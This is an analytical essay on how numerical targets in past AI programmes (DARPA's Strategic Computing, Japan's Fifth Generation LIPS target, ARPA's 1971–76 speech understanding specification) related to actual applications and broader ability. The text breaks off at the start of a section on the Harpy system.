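# Performance targets in past AI programmes and what they predicted

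## Targets, milestones and what it means for a metric to predict

Since the 1950s, the people who fund and run artificial intelligence (AI) programmes have promised machines that would draw a given number of logical inferences per second, understand a given number of spoken words, drive at a given speed or search a given number of chess positions before each move. A metric is any quantity that researchers measure and report as a sign of progress. A target is a value of a metric that a programme commits in advance to reaching. A milestone is an observable achievement that someone names in advance and sets a date for, such as a driverless vehicle crossing open country by a given year. Many of these programmes ultimately aimed to build a machine with something like general intelligence, so it matters whether reaching a target indicated how close they were to that aim.

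The table lists five programmes that organised much of their work around such numbers. The Japanese figures come from Gaines's mid-1980s survey, *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*.

| Programme | Dates | Sponsor | Headline metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Understanding Research | 1971–1976 | ARPA, the US defence research agency (DARPA from 1972) | Vocabulary size and errors in understanding speech |
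| Fifth Generation Computer Project | From April 1982 | MITI, Japan's trade and industry ministry | Logical inferences per second: 30,000 on an early machine, 1 billion as the ultimate aim |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | DARPA | Staged milestones, among them vehicle speed and rules processed per second |
| Cyc | From 1984 | MCC, a US industry consortium, at first | Facts and rules in the knowledge base |
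| Deep Blue | 1989–1997 | IBM | Chess positions searched per second |

### Why funders ask for numbers

Between 1981 and 1983, DARPA officials argued over whether to set dated targets at all. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) reconstructs the argument from interviews and successive drafts of the plan. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted a large new sum for microelectronics, computer architecture and AI, three fields he thought were ripe for progress. Robert Cooper, an electrical engineer who had directed NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, took over DARPA in 1981. He liked the proposal but thought he could not sell it, because no one could tell whether the right sum was $600 million or $700 million, or what the extra money would buy. He wanted named military applications with a date for each, and intermediate benchmarks to show that the work was on course.

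Kahn also expected applications, but he denied that anyone could specify or date them before doing the research. His favourite comparison was with the explorers Lewis and Clark, who would not have needed to go if they could have described what they would find. The engineers of the Apollo programme knew their destination and roughly how to get there, so they could draw up a schedule. In research, early results make some approaches possible and rule out others, and Kahn wanted to start several at once and redirect the effort as he learned. On this view, a missed milestone is weak evidence of failure, because a slow line of work may be the one that succeeds, and no one can identify it in advance.

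A funder who accepts Kahn's position has no point at which to stop. Roland and Shiman challenge his own analogy by asking how Lewis and Clark knew where to go next. George Heilmeier, an earlier DARPA director, had pressed researchers in much the same way in the 1970s, and the agency still uses his questions. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight of them for anyone proposing a project, including how long the work will take and what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success.

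Cooper also had a political reason. In *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper* (Norberg, 1993), he explained that Congress had twice refused to raise DARPA's budget for basic research. He therefore wanted a large, highly visible programme with specific objectives, from which he could quietly divert money to basic research. He spoke of taking $30 or $40 million out of $100 million. University researchers disliked the objectives but accepted the money. In a later interview for DARPA (2007), Cooper said that anyone who holds a research budget is drawn towards engineering projects, because they show results in three to five years at most, and with more certainty than basic research. A dated target could make research resemble such a project, which is a good reason to set one but doesn't make the date more likely to be right.

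Cooper mostly got his way. In a draft of May 1983, Kahn gave years for much of the hardware. Logic machines, for instance, were to go from 10,000 inferences per second to 100,000 by 1986 and 100 million by 1990. For AI itself he gave targets without dates, such as speech systems that would handle 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy cockpit. Cooper then had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist newly recruited from Xerox, rewrite the plan, and under pressure Kahn supplied the missing dates. To get them, he asked specialists, most of them from the research community that DARPA already supported, where their fields could be in five or ten years with suitable funding. They were to be ambitious without promising the impossible. The dates in the plan of October 1983 were therefore expert guesses that assumed suitable funding, which some of the experts could hope to receive.

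Setting dates for research raises a deeper problem, which Roland and Shiman identify in the work of the application designers, who had to plan around technology that did not yet exist. If the researchers could be relied on to deliver it on time, the research was perhaps not very challenging. If they could not, the designers would have to fall back on what they could already buy. Targets in general have the same problem. We learn little when a programme reaches a target that was safe enough to date, and nobody can defend a date for a target that depends on a breakthrough. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment in the *Communications of the ACM*, judged the initiative basically sound but perhaps flawed by overscheduling.

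### Kinds of metric

The numbers in these plans measure different things. Some measure inputs, such as hardware speed or the amount of stored knowledge or computation. MITI funded a second computer project alongside the Fifth Generation, whose target was almost purely an input: a machine that could perform 10 billion arithmetic operations a second with a billion bytes of memory. Other metrics measure performance on a named task, such as the share of military vehicles that a vision system identifies correctly at a distance of one mile. Combined scores, which became prominent much later, merge results from many tasks into one figure.

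Planners often derived an input target from a task target. The Strategic Computing plan included an unmanned reconnaissance vehicle that would travel 50 kilometres cross-country at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The planners called for an expert system to drive it. An expert system is a program that imitates human performance in one narrow domain, typically by applying if-then rules taken from specialists. They estimated that the vehicle would need about 6,500 rules, applied at a rate of 7,000 a second. Expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

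The estimate may have been reasonable, but it can only rule computers out. If the vehicle needs 7,000 rules a second, a computer that manages 100 cannot drive it, but one that manages 7,000 may still fail because the rules may be wrong or the vision system may classify a shadow as a ditch. Kahn had warned in his first proposal, in 1982, that speed alone would not produce intelligent machines.

Task metrics are closer to what people care about, though they still don't match it exactly. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) describe a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) as a concrete stand-in for a more general problem that researchers hope to solve. They examined 2,298 benchmark datasets and found that for 77 per cent of them researchers had reported only one type of performance metric.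 The most common metric was accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. A single figure can mislead badly. If 95 per cent of the items in a test belong to one category, a program that names that category every time, without looking at the items, scores 95 per cent.

*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) builds on work by José Hernández-Orallo and proposes a hierarchy with specific tasks at the bottom, abilities such as vision or language in the middle, and general intelligence at the top. A combined score uses a sample of tasks to estimate something higher in the hierarchy. The quality of that estimate depends on which tasks the score's designers sample and on whether success at those tasks carries over to tasks they left out.

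### Two meanings of "predict"

People who say that a metric predicts progress may mean that its future values can be forecast from its past trend. This is extrapolation, and it succeeds if the metric keeps moving as expected. They may instead mean that the metric has predictive validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a score predicts a different outcome that the score is meant to stand for.

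Moore's law is the standard example of extrapolation in computing. It is named after Gordon Moore of Intel, who observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular interval. If a chip holds N₀ components now and the doubling time is d years, the forecast for t years ahead is N₀ × 2^(t/d). Gaines put the doubling time at one year up to 1973 and at eighteen months from then until 1984, and he expected it to lengthen further. He also reported that engineers were confident that chips with a billion devices would arrive by 2000. The formula could explain their confidence, but its forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from a chip of about a million devices in 1984, a doubling time of eighteen months gives 1.6 billion by 2000, whereas two years gives only about 256 million.

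Other technologies show similar trends to chips. Brundage cites research in which a simple exponential curve fitted progress in a wide range of technologies surprisingly well, though he adds that finding the right metric is not always easy. It also seems easier to forecast a trend than to forecast which devices will sustain it. Gaines looked back at a 1974 forecast that computers in the 1980s would use magnetic bubble memory, which lost out because semiconductors improved so much.

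None of this bears on predictive validity. Someone learning Spanish from flashcards adds twenty words a day and calculates that she will know 2,000 after a hundred days. On the hundredth day she tests herself and the count is right, but when she visits Madrid she cannot follow a conversation. She extrapolated the count correctly, yet it did not predict her ability to follow speech, which also depends on recognising words run together and on grammar she never practised. The count had some value because conversation requires vocabulary, but a necessary ingredient can grow on schedule for years without producing the intended result.

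Psychologists test a score's predictive validity by collecting scores from many people and checking whether those with higher scores did better later. Even if they did, the link can weaken once people try to raise the score itself, an effect called Goodhart's law.

### What counts as broader ability

A test of predictive validity also needs an agreed outcome, and AI has none. Many surveys of researchers ask when "human-level AI" will arrive. Brundage reports that some respondents object to the idea, arguing that machines already far exceed people in certain areas, so there is no single level to reach. An older criterion, the Turing test, asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Another candidate is breadth, which treats a system as more general the more kinds of task it does well. A stricter version requires one system to have all the abilities and combine them. Brundage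 gives the example of a customer service job that takes both language and perception. One program that is good at language and another that is good at perception do not show that anyone can automate the job, because combining the two may be the hard part.

The early programmes also differed in how they defined their goals. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the main committee of the Fifth Generation project, wrote of raising machine intelligence to match that of a human being. The Strategic Computing plan aimed only for "a broad base of machine intelligence technology", a goal so loose that it is hard to say what would count as missing it. The choice of definition can reverse a judgement about progress. A chess machine that beats every human player has passed the human level at one task but is no more general than before. The most useful definition for judging what a metric predicted is the broad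 one, that general intelligence is the ability to perform well across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Sources still differ on how wide the range and how good the performance must be.

### Three questions, and the evidence for answering them

We can ask three questions about every programme. Did it reach its target? Did the application its sponsors intended follow? Did broader ability follow, meaning competence at tasks the programme had not prepared for? The answers can differ. Engineers can hit a speed target and never build the product, or miss the target and find that a slower machine is good enough. When Norberg asked Cooper how he had judged success, Cooper gave two tests. The first was whether the new ideas got into military systems, which is the question about applications, and in 1993 he thought that was still undecided. The second was how many PhD graduates with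 expertise in the key technologies the money had produced. Those graduates are a real benefit, but none of the three questions covers them, and a programme could produce them while missing every milestone.

The evidence is limited. There were only a handful of programmes, far too few for the statistical check that psychologists would run, and each had its own metric. There was also no control group, such as a second Strategic Computing programme with the same money but no milestones, and chips were getting faster throughout the period regardless of what any one agency did. An advance that came after a target therefore cannot simply be credited to the programme that set it.

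Targets also changed. Kahn's first proposal, in September 1982, named sixteen areas of AI; the draft of May 1983 named twelve, and the plan of October 1983 four. Over the same period, the planned autonomous vehicle changed from an underwater vehicle to a land vehicle. These changes came before the first year on the plan's time lines. Changes midway through a programme make it even harder to judge whether it "reached its target", because the answer depends on which version of the target is used. Roland and Shiman found that participants and observers always measured Strategic Computing against the programme they thought its founders had intended, and that even DARPA veterans disagreed about its goals.

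Much of the testimony comes from people with a stake in it. When Cooper called his way of managing projects a good process, Norberg remarked that this could sound self-serving, and Cooper replied that most people who looked at the results would agree with him. DARPA commissioned the study by the historians Roland and Shiman, and its agents pressed for a manuscript the agency would find acceptable. The funding ran out before the work was complete. Roland and Shiman saw no sign of a cover-up, but they never gained full access to the agency's records and got more and better documents from former employees' garages, attics and basements.

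## Logical inferences per second in Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project measured the speed of its hardware in logical inferences per second (LIPS). MITI funded the project, and in 1982 it and the country's computer manufacturers founded a laboratory to run it, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). Ten years later, ICOT had computers that ran at 100 million LIPS (100 MLIPS) or more, reaching the lower end of the range its planners had set in 1981. Because the project met this target, we can examine what other results came with that speed.

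### What counts as one inference

In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules and asks a question, and the computer searches for a proof. In most other languages, she writes instructions in the order the computer should carry them out. Suppose a program in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, contains two facts, that Ann is Ben's parent and that Ben is Cara's parent, and one rule: X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y and Y is the parent of Z. If someone asks for Ann's grandchild, the computer matches the question to the conclusion of the rule, which leaves two smaller questions: who is Ann's child, and who is that person's child? It matches each of these to a fact and returns "Cara". Each match is one inference, so this answer took three. Programmers also call an inference a procedure call, because it does the job of a subroutine call in other languages.

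If the program lists another of Ann's children before Ben, and that child has no children, the computer tries that child, fails, goes back and tries Ben. Programmers call this backtracking. Because of it, every Prolog program automatically searches through the alternatives.

People who quoted figures in logical inferences per second (LIPS) counted different things. In the *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers, 1979-1980* (1981), published by the Japan Information Processing Development Center, which MITI had asked to plan the project, Tohru Moto-oka's committee defined one LIPS as one syllogism per second. It estimated that a syllogism took an existing computer 100 to 1,000 instructions. The magazine COMPUTE! (1983) equated an inference with one IF/THEN statement, and engineers who tested Prolog systems counted procedure calls. These can be very different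 amounts of work. Expert systems of the time applied only 50 to 100 rules a second, yet the committee rated existing computers at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS.

### The standard test

The usual way to measure LIPS was to have the computer reverse a list of 30 items by a deliberately inefficient method called "naive reverse". Quintus Computer Systems' *BENCH.PL* (1984), a test program from the Prolog supplier, contains the standard version. It removes the first item, reverses the rest of the list, and then attaches the first item to the end, which requires stepping through the whole list every time.

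The number of calls is easy to work out. For a list of n items, the reversing procedure runs once on the full list and once on each shorter list down to the empty one, which makes n + 1 calls. Attaching an item to the end of a list of k items takes k + 1 calls, and the program does this for every k from 0 to n − 1. That adds 1 + 2 + … + n, or n(n + 1)/2. The total is

(n + 1) + n(n + 1)/2 = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2.

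For 30 items this comes to 31 + 465 = 496 calls. A computer that completes N reversals in T seconds therefore scores 496N/T LIPS. The Quintus program also times an empty loop and subtracts that time, so the overhead of repeating the test doesn't count.

On this test, 100 MLIPS means reversing a 30-item list about 200,000 times a second. Computers in 1981 ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, or 20 to 200 reversals a second.

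A sensible program reverses the same list by moving each item from the front of one list to the front of another, which takes 31 calls, one-sixteenth as many. LIPS counts every step, whether or not the job needs it, so a computer with one-sixteenth of the rating would finish at the same time if it ran the better program. For a list of 1,000 items, the factor grows from 16 to 501.

Programmers at Quintus Computer Systems described naive reverse as an "expensive, and therefore stupid" method, useful because it generates many calls. They conceded that one simple benchmark cannot show much, and they wanted buyers to look at memory use, debugging tools and much else as well. But they defended the test on the grounds that Prolog developers had used it for over a decade and had found that systems which did well on it tended to do well on more complex programs, because calling procedures and building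 data structures is most of what Prolog does. *library(lips)* (2023), part of the ECLiPSe logic programming system still in use, supplies the same test but calls it "infamous" and warns that it indicates only the speed of list processing.

Both views can be right. Quintus claimed that a LIPS score predicts how fast other Prolog programs will run, which is a narrow kind of predictive validity. It made no claim about whether those programs would do anything intelligent.

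### The plan of 1981

The planners of the Fifth Generation project based it on the hypothesis that inference over stored knowledge is the core of intelligent work. ICOT's engineers gave the same reason for choosing logic programming. *The Personal Sequential Inference Machine (PSI)*, by Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues, calls inference the key mechanism of a system that handles knowledge. If the hypothesis was right, inferences per second measured how much thinking a computer could do.

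Moto-oka's committee set the target at 100 MLIPS to 1 GLIPS, which was 1,000 to 100,000 times its estimate for existing computers. Most of the increase was to come from parallel processing, in which many processors work on one problem at once. Koichi Furukawa, who had sat on the planning task group, gave the number of processors as a thousand, in an account relayed by Kahaner (1993) in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. Each processor would then need to run at 100,000 to 1 million LIPS, which was between one and ten times the speed of the best computers of 1981, so the ambitious part was getting a thousand of them to work together.

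The committee also set numbers for what the computers should do:

| Application | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | – | 100,000 words, 90 per cent accuracy, at most 30 per cent of the cost of human translation |
| Question answering | 2,000 words, 1,000 rules | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules |
| Voice-driven typewriter | Several hundred to several thousand words | About 10,000 words, with automatic correction |
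| Speaker identification | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people |
| Picture store | About 10,000 items | About 100,000 items, each retrieved in a tenth of a second on average |
| Knowledge base machine | 2,000 rules, 1 million data items | 20,000 rules, 100 million data items |
| The game of Go | Amateur sub-grade 10 | Amateur grade 1 |

These targets mix measures of task performance with measures of input. A Go grade is hard to fake, since the program has to beat people who hold it, but a count of 10,000 rules shows only how much someone has typed in. The translation target looks like the most demanding because it specifies both accuracy and cost, but the committee didn't say what the 90 per cent accuracy referred to. If it meant words, a 20-word sentence would contain two mistakes on average, and a human editor might have to check every line. The statement of targets also includes no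 calculation deriving the inference rate from the applications, though DARPA's planners had attempted one for their vehicle.

The speed target and the thousand processors lasted to the end of the project, but the numerical targets for applications did not last as well. A summary by JIPDEC (1982) still listed translation, question answering, speech, pictures and problem solving as the basic applications. When Furukawa later described the project's goals, he named the thousand processors and the range of LIPS, but none of the figures for applications. ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, a restatement from 1992, describes the purpose as combining knowledge processing with parallel processing through logic programming. Some work on applications did continue. When MITI approved the final stage, Tech Monitor reported that the prototype was to interpret human speech. Language research also went on, including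 a program for understanding text and a large Japanese–English dictionary. However, these were lines of research without measurable targets.

A practical reason for this was that ICOT could plan how to reach a given number of LIPS by designing a processor, connecting many copies of it and writing a language to run on them. No one could draw up a similar plan for translating with 90 per cent accuracy.

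### The first machines

ICOT started with a workstation for its own programmers, the Personal Sequential Inference Machine (PSI), which made one inference at a time. Nishikawa and colleagues designed its hardware specially for logic and aimed for 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS. They noted that an existing Prolog system achieved about the same speed on a DEC-2060, a commercial mainframe without such hardware.

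PSI's designers cared more about memory than speed. The Prolog system on the DEC machine gave its users 256,000 words of memory, and the designers wanted at least ten times as much. PSI could take up to 16 million words. Users can wait for a slow computer, but a program that runs out of memory can't continue. Even at the start of a project with a speed target, the people who wrote the programs thought memory was holding them back more.

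Two faster machines followed, the successor PSI-II and CHI, a related machine from the manufacturer NEC. In late 1988 several American computer scientists went to Tokyo for ICOT's conference, and their reports fill much of an issue of the Office of Naval Research Far East's *Scientific Information Bulletin* (1989). William Dally of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put PSI-II at 300 KLIPS and CHI at 500 KLIPS. He called this performance modest, but the machines' enormous memories struck him. Joseph Goguen of Oxford saw CHI matching DNA sequences with what he called impressive efficiency.

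ICOT then joined 64 PSI-II processors into a parallel computer, the Multi-PSI. When Goguen saw it, it had been running for only two weeks, on rather simple programs, and nobody had comprehensive performance figures. He thought ICOT's work on hardware was "quite ordinary" and behind schedule. Dally, who designed parallel computers, praised the engineering but found few new ideas in it. He couldn't get figures for how long one processor took to send a message to another, but had the impression that it was 50 to 500 millionths of a second. At its rated speed, a PSI-II makes 15 to 150 inferences in that time, so sharing work between processors saves time only if each message transfers much more work than that.

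### A new language and a different inference

By this time ICOT had moved away from Prolog, which describes a single line of reasoning. According to Furukawa, whose account Kahaner relayed, Prolog could not express several things happening at once. ICOT's researchers studied British and Israeli work on parallel logic languages, and one of them, Kazunori Ueda, designed a simpler one called Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). A Horn clause is the kind of if-then rule that Prolog uses. GHC became the core of KL1, the language of ICOT's parallel machines. Furukawa considered it the most important achievement in the project's success.

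In GHC each rule begins with a test, the guard. When several rules could apply, the computer checks their guards, picks a rule that passes, and discards the rest for good. In the family example, a program that committed itself to Ann's childless child would fail to find Cara. Committing to one rule makes parallel work far easier, because a processor can pass on a result without later having to withdraw it from every processor that has used it. But KL1 gave up Prolog's automatic search, so a programmer who wants to explore alternatives has to write the search herself.

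Goguen thought GHC was an elegant solution for writing system software, but added that its meaning "has little to do with logic, despite the Horn clause syntax". If he was right, a step in KL1 may not be a logical inference as the term was used in 1981.

The final machines, the Parallel Inference Machines (PIM), ran KL1. They came in several models, each with its processors grouped into clusters. Dally reported a plan for 128 clusters of eight, or 1,024 processors. At the end of the project, ICOT asked foreign researchers to evaluate it. One of them, Tärnlund, put the performance of a PIM at about 100 MLIPS in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*. He added that "these LIPS may not quite be the original LIPS", but still judged that the project had more than reached its bold target. The highest figure comes from an American evaluation, *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (Feigenbaum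 and Shrobe, 1993), which gave the measured rate as 150 MLIPS, within the planned range.

The change of language probably explains Tärnlund's caution. A Prolog inference can include the bookkeeping that lets the computer return to a choice later. A KL1 inference doesn't need this, but it must check guards and may have to wait for data from another processor. Furukawa's figures imply that a PIM processor ran at about 200,000 LIPS and a Multi-PSI processor at about 80,000. The Multi-PSI used PSI-II processors, which Dally had rated at 300,000 LIPS running alone in a language derived from Prolog. These figures are rough and come from different people, but they suggest that the same hardware took longer to perform an inference in KL1 than in the Prolog-derived language, even though the KL1 inference didn't include search.

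Naive reverse, the standard test of logical inferences per second, does not measure a language's ability to search. Only one rule fits at each step, so the computer never needs to go back and try another, and a language without search can score as well as one with it.

| Machine | Processors | Rate in LIPS | Reversals of a 30-item list per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 1 | 20,000–30,000 (design goal) | 40–60 |
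| PSI-II | 1 | 300,000 | 600 |
| CHI | 1 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Multi-PSI | 64 | About 5 million (implied by Furukawa's figures) | 10,000 |
| PIM | Up to 1,024 planned | 100–150 million | 200,000–300,000 |

The last column converts each rate at 496 calls per reversal. It only gives a sense of scale, since ICOT's engineers didn't necessarily get every rate from this test.

### Ordinary processors

All of the gain from PSI-II to PIM came from adding processors. Each PIM processor runs at 200,000 LIPS, no faster than the single PSI-II of some years before, so reaching 100 MLIPS takes 500 of them. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) also credits parallelism with meeting the target.

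It is harder to show that special hardware for logic helped. PSI's target was only to match a DEC mainframe. During his visit, Dally also looked at a 1984 NEC supercomputer whose ordinary, non-parallel processor could execute up to 166 million instructions a second. At the Japanese committee's conversion rate of 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference, that is 166,000 to 1.66 million LIPS, a range that includes the speeds of PSI-II and CHI. The comparison is crude, because it sets a peak rate against a benchmark result and the processor was part of a very expensive computer. But Dally thought NEC could have sold the processor by itself for workstations.

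Press coverage of the final stage also suggests that the project's lead over ordinary computers had shrunk. According to Tech Monitor, the prototype was to outperform the best conventional mainframes by 500 times. If both were measured in the same way, those mainframes already ran at 200,000 to 2 million LIPS, two to twenty times the best rate the committee had reported in 1981. The target had stayed the same for ten years, so general improvements in chips had made it easier to reach.

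Bibel wondered whether general-purpose parallel computers would have served as well as PIM or better, and thought that nobody could yet say. ICOT's next step suggests that they would have. Large KL1 programs would run properly only on ICOT's own machines, which hardly anyone else had, so the project used its two-year continuation, from 1993, to move the language to UNIX computers, the standard workstations and servers of the time.

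### The verdicts

MITI spent about 54 billion yen on the project over eleven years: about 8 billion for the first stage, 22 billion for the second, 21 billion for 1989 to 1991 and 3.6 billion for an extra year of evaluation and improvement. The full cost was probably higher, because the manufacturers lent their staff and Dally had the impression that they also donated many of the components.

The evaluations that ICOT collected in 1992 were mostly enthusiastic. Bibel called the project "an outstanding success". He had seen programs speed up almost in proportion to the number of processors and was amazed by how much parallel software ICOT had written in about two and a half years. From this he concluded that logic makes software production more efficient by orders of magnitude. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven (1992) called the project a major success,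 mainly for its effect on software research in Japan and on how governments organise joint research.

ICOT chose its evaluators from overseas researchers who had already collaborated with the project, as Uchida and Fuchi explain in *Preface*. Bibel disclosed that he had known the project's leaders since 1979, had given an invited lecture at their first conference and had spent two weeks at ICOT in 1990. His first-hand observation about speed-ups is valuable, but his claim about productivity is much weaker because no second team wrote the same programs in an ordinary programming language for comparison. Tärnlund said he would judge the project by its research plan for parallel inference and not by its wider vision. Reaching 100 MLIPS meets a large part of that standard.

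Feigenbaum was not hostile to the project either. With Pamela McCorduck he had written *The Fifth Generation* (1983), which presented it to Americans as a serious challenge. He and Shrobe praised KL1 as an excellent system for parallel logic programming, but reported that ICOT had built its applications only as demonstrations and that none were in regular use. The manufacturers lost interest because they saw no stream of applications that worked well for customers, and because they had to use a language outside the mainstream. These companies co-owned ICOT and had supplied its staff, so they knew the technology as well as anyone and had a strong incentive to sell it. Their loss of interest is the strongest evidence on the second of our three questions, whether the intended applications followed.

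Some of the project's defenders reply that this is the wrong test. In 1988 Jane Liu of the University of Illinois told Shunichi Uchida, who headed one of ICOT's laboratories, that she expected the prototype to have far less impact than people had anticipated in 1982. As she recounts in the Office of Naval Research Far East bulletin, he answered that the machine would matter much less than the young engineers who had trained on it, hundreds of whom would go back to their companies. He compared the project to two American ones, Multics and Illiac IV, which produced lasting ideas and a generation of leading researchers even though critics could fairly call the machines too little and too late. Robert Cooper made the same argument about the PhD graduates DARPA had funded.

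This argument has some support. Companies kept sending people to ICOT, and one of them, an engineer at Oki Electric, told Liu how much he had gained from his time there. But Liu suggested that firms with strong laboratories, such as NEC, had less to gain. Even if the main product was trained engineers, that doesn't justify the metric, because they would have been trained just as well on machines that reached 50 MLIPS.

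Treleaven's defence has a similar weakness. He granted that the forecasts for speech had been too ambitious, but rejected the complaint that ICOT shouldn't have relied on logic alone, arguing that no alternative existed in 1982. He thought the most valuable part was the plan itself and the way it brought experts together. He added that the plan for MITI's next programme was almost the same document with neural networks in place of logic. He meant this as praise, but if the planners could replace the central hypothesis and keep the rest, the rest never depended much on whether inference was the key to intelligence.

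### ICOT's forecast for 2000

At the end of the project, Furukawa extrapolated from ICOT's machines. A PIM processor with its memory filled one circuit board. He expected ten processors to fit on a board by 2000, and 500 to 1,000 in a large cabinet. He estimated that a board would run at 20 MLIPS, a hundred times the speed of a PIM board, because it would have ten times as many processors, each ten times as fast. Fifty such boards would reach 1 GLIPS, the upper end of the 1981 target.

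Furukawa cautiously assumed that each processor would become ten times faster over eight years. The speed of ICOT's sequential machines had quadrupled every three years, which would have given a factor of about 40 over the same period, but he doubted that future technology could keep up that pace.

ICOT never built the cabinet because its continuation project dealt only with software, but we can roughly check whether the speed was achievable. Personal computers with one-gigahertz processors went on sale in 2000. If such a chip executes about a billion instructions a second, it runs at 1 to 10 MLIPS by the committee's conversion, and Furukawa had assumed 2. A cabinet with several hundred of these chips would have approached or exceeded 1 GLIPS, so the forecast holds up well as an extrapolation of hardware speed. Furukawa also expected parallel machines to provide the speed that various knowledge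 processing applications would soon need, and this part of his forecast depended on speed being what those applications lacked.

### Why speed was not enough

For most of them it wasn't, partly because of how search grows. If ten rules could apply at every step of an argument, there are ten possible one-step chains, 100 two-step chains and 100,000 five-step chains. At one inference per chain, a computer running at 100,000 LIPS can check all the five-step chains in a second. At 100 MLIPS, a thousand times faster, it can check all the eight-step chains in the same time, a gain of three steps. To go much further, a program needs a way to pick out the chains worth following, which LIPS doesn't measure.

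A program also needs knowledge to reason from. A translation program can derive both readings of "She saw the man with the telescope" in a few millionths of a second, but choosing between them takes knowledge of the situation, which somebody has to supply in a usable form. With speech, the computer has to identify the sounds before it has any words to reason about. The committee listed this as a separate research problem in 1981, and none of the hardware that raised the LIPS figure was designed to solve it.

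Programs also could not always reach the rated speed, because a rating of 100 MLIPS assumes that every processor is busy. If 1 per cent of a program's inferences have to happen one after another, 500 processors run it only about 83 times faster than one does, at about 17 MLIPS. Bibel did see speed-ups nearly proportional to the number of processors, but only "in a number of cases".

Speed and memory did help with problems that were already well defined and simply large, such as matching DNA sequences. Furukawa's list of parallel applications includes genetic information processing, along with circuit design, theorem proving, natural language processing and legal reasoning. The inference rate was a reasonable guide to how fast the machines would do work that people already knew how to specify, but they did not know how to specify the translation and conversation goals of 1981.

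ICOT might have found this out sooner. Some critics complained that it tested its approach on applications too late, and Bibel answered that nobody could demonstrate the approach before the machines and basic software were complete. That is true of the full-speed system, but the 1981 plan had also included a smaller test, a question-answering program with 2,000 words and 1,000 rules that was due after five years and would then be evaluated. The PSI machines had ample memory for an experiment of that size. If ICOT had treated such interim targets as seriously as the inference rate, it could have learned what was limiting the applications before spending some 25 billion yen on the final stage.

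## Pass marks for speech understanding, 1971–1976

In 1971, ARPA accepted a specification for a machine that understands speech, with a maximum error rate and a deadline, before anyone had built such a machine. This was a stricter arrangement than the speech and translation targets that ICOT's planners listed in 1981, which the project later dropped. In 1976, researchers tested four systems against ARPA's specification, and one clearly passed.

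### The specification of 1971

Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, suspected that speech would be a far better way to give a computer information than typing. ARPA brought together specialists in computing, linguistics and phonetics under Allen Newell of Carnegie-Mellon University. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) records an account of the negotiation by Bill Woods of the contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN). ARPA asked whether the group could build a system in three years that would handle 10,000 words from any number of speakers, in real time and with background noise. After a couple of days the specialists said no, but they thought an easier version, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, had a good chance in five years.

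*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reproduces the resulting specification. The system had to accept connected speech (whole sentences without pauses between words) from many cooperative speakers of General American English, talking into a good microphone in a quiet room. Engineers could tune it slightly for each speaker. It had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words with less than 10 per cent semantic error, and take no more than "a few times real time" on a computer executing 100 million instructions per second. The group wanted a demonstration in 1976, "with a moderate chance of success".

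Raj Reddy led the Carnegie-Mellon team that built two of the four systems. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, he put the computing budget at about 300 million instructions per second of speech. He also recalled that almost nobody had experience with connected speech in 1971, so the numbers were expert guesses, like the dates in DARPA's 1983 plan.

A tester could check the figures for vocabulary, error and computing, but it was harder to say how many speakers counted as "many", or what would satisfy the group's further request for "graceful interaction". The specification set no minimum difficulty for the language people would speak to the machine. It allowed "a highly artificial syntax" and a highly constrained task, and left each contractor to decide how artificial and how constrained to make them.

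### Semantic error

*Speech Understanding Research* (Walker, 1973), a Stanford Research Institute (SRI) report, distinguishes speech recognition, which produces a transcript of the words, from speech understanding, which works out what the speaker wants done even when the system mishears individual words. ARPA's programme aimed for understanding and defined its measure of error accordingly.

At Carnegie-Mellon, the user asked a database of documents spoken questions, and the program converted each into a formal query. Erman and colleagues count a sentence as semantically correct if its query is identical to the one a perfect transcript would have produced. Semantic error is the percentage of test sentences that fail this check.

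One of their examples is "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which becomes an instruction to narrow the current list of papers to those two authors. If the program mistakes only "are" for "were", the query comes out the same, so the sentence counts as correct. If it mistakes only "Feigenbaum" for "Weizenbaum", a name that Hearsay-II considered while processing this sentence, the user gets the wrong papers and the sentence counts as an error. At the end of 1976, Hearsay-II got at least one word wrong in 19 per cent of its test sentences, but its semantic error rate was only 9 per cent.

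Leniency about words made sense because the sounds alone often don't determine them. Woods told the workshop about experiments in which people read spectrograms, which are pictures of the energy in a recording at each frequency. The readers misidentified about 25 per cent of the individual sounds, even though they could give several possible answers. They then used a computer to look up words that fitted their partial descriptions, chose the ones that made sense together, and identified 96 per cent of the words correctly. Nearly all the remaining mistakes were confusions between "a" and "the".

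Programs could use the same kind of knowledge. In an early SRI demonstration, a program analysed the sentence "Put the black block in the box." The researchers had to type in "put", "the" and "in" because the program could not yet test for those words. At the last word, the program first found a weak match with "black", rejected it because the sentence could not end with an adjective, and then found "box". A program can correct more mistakes in this way when its grammar permits fewer sentences.

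### How Harpy worked

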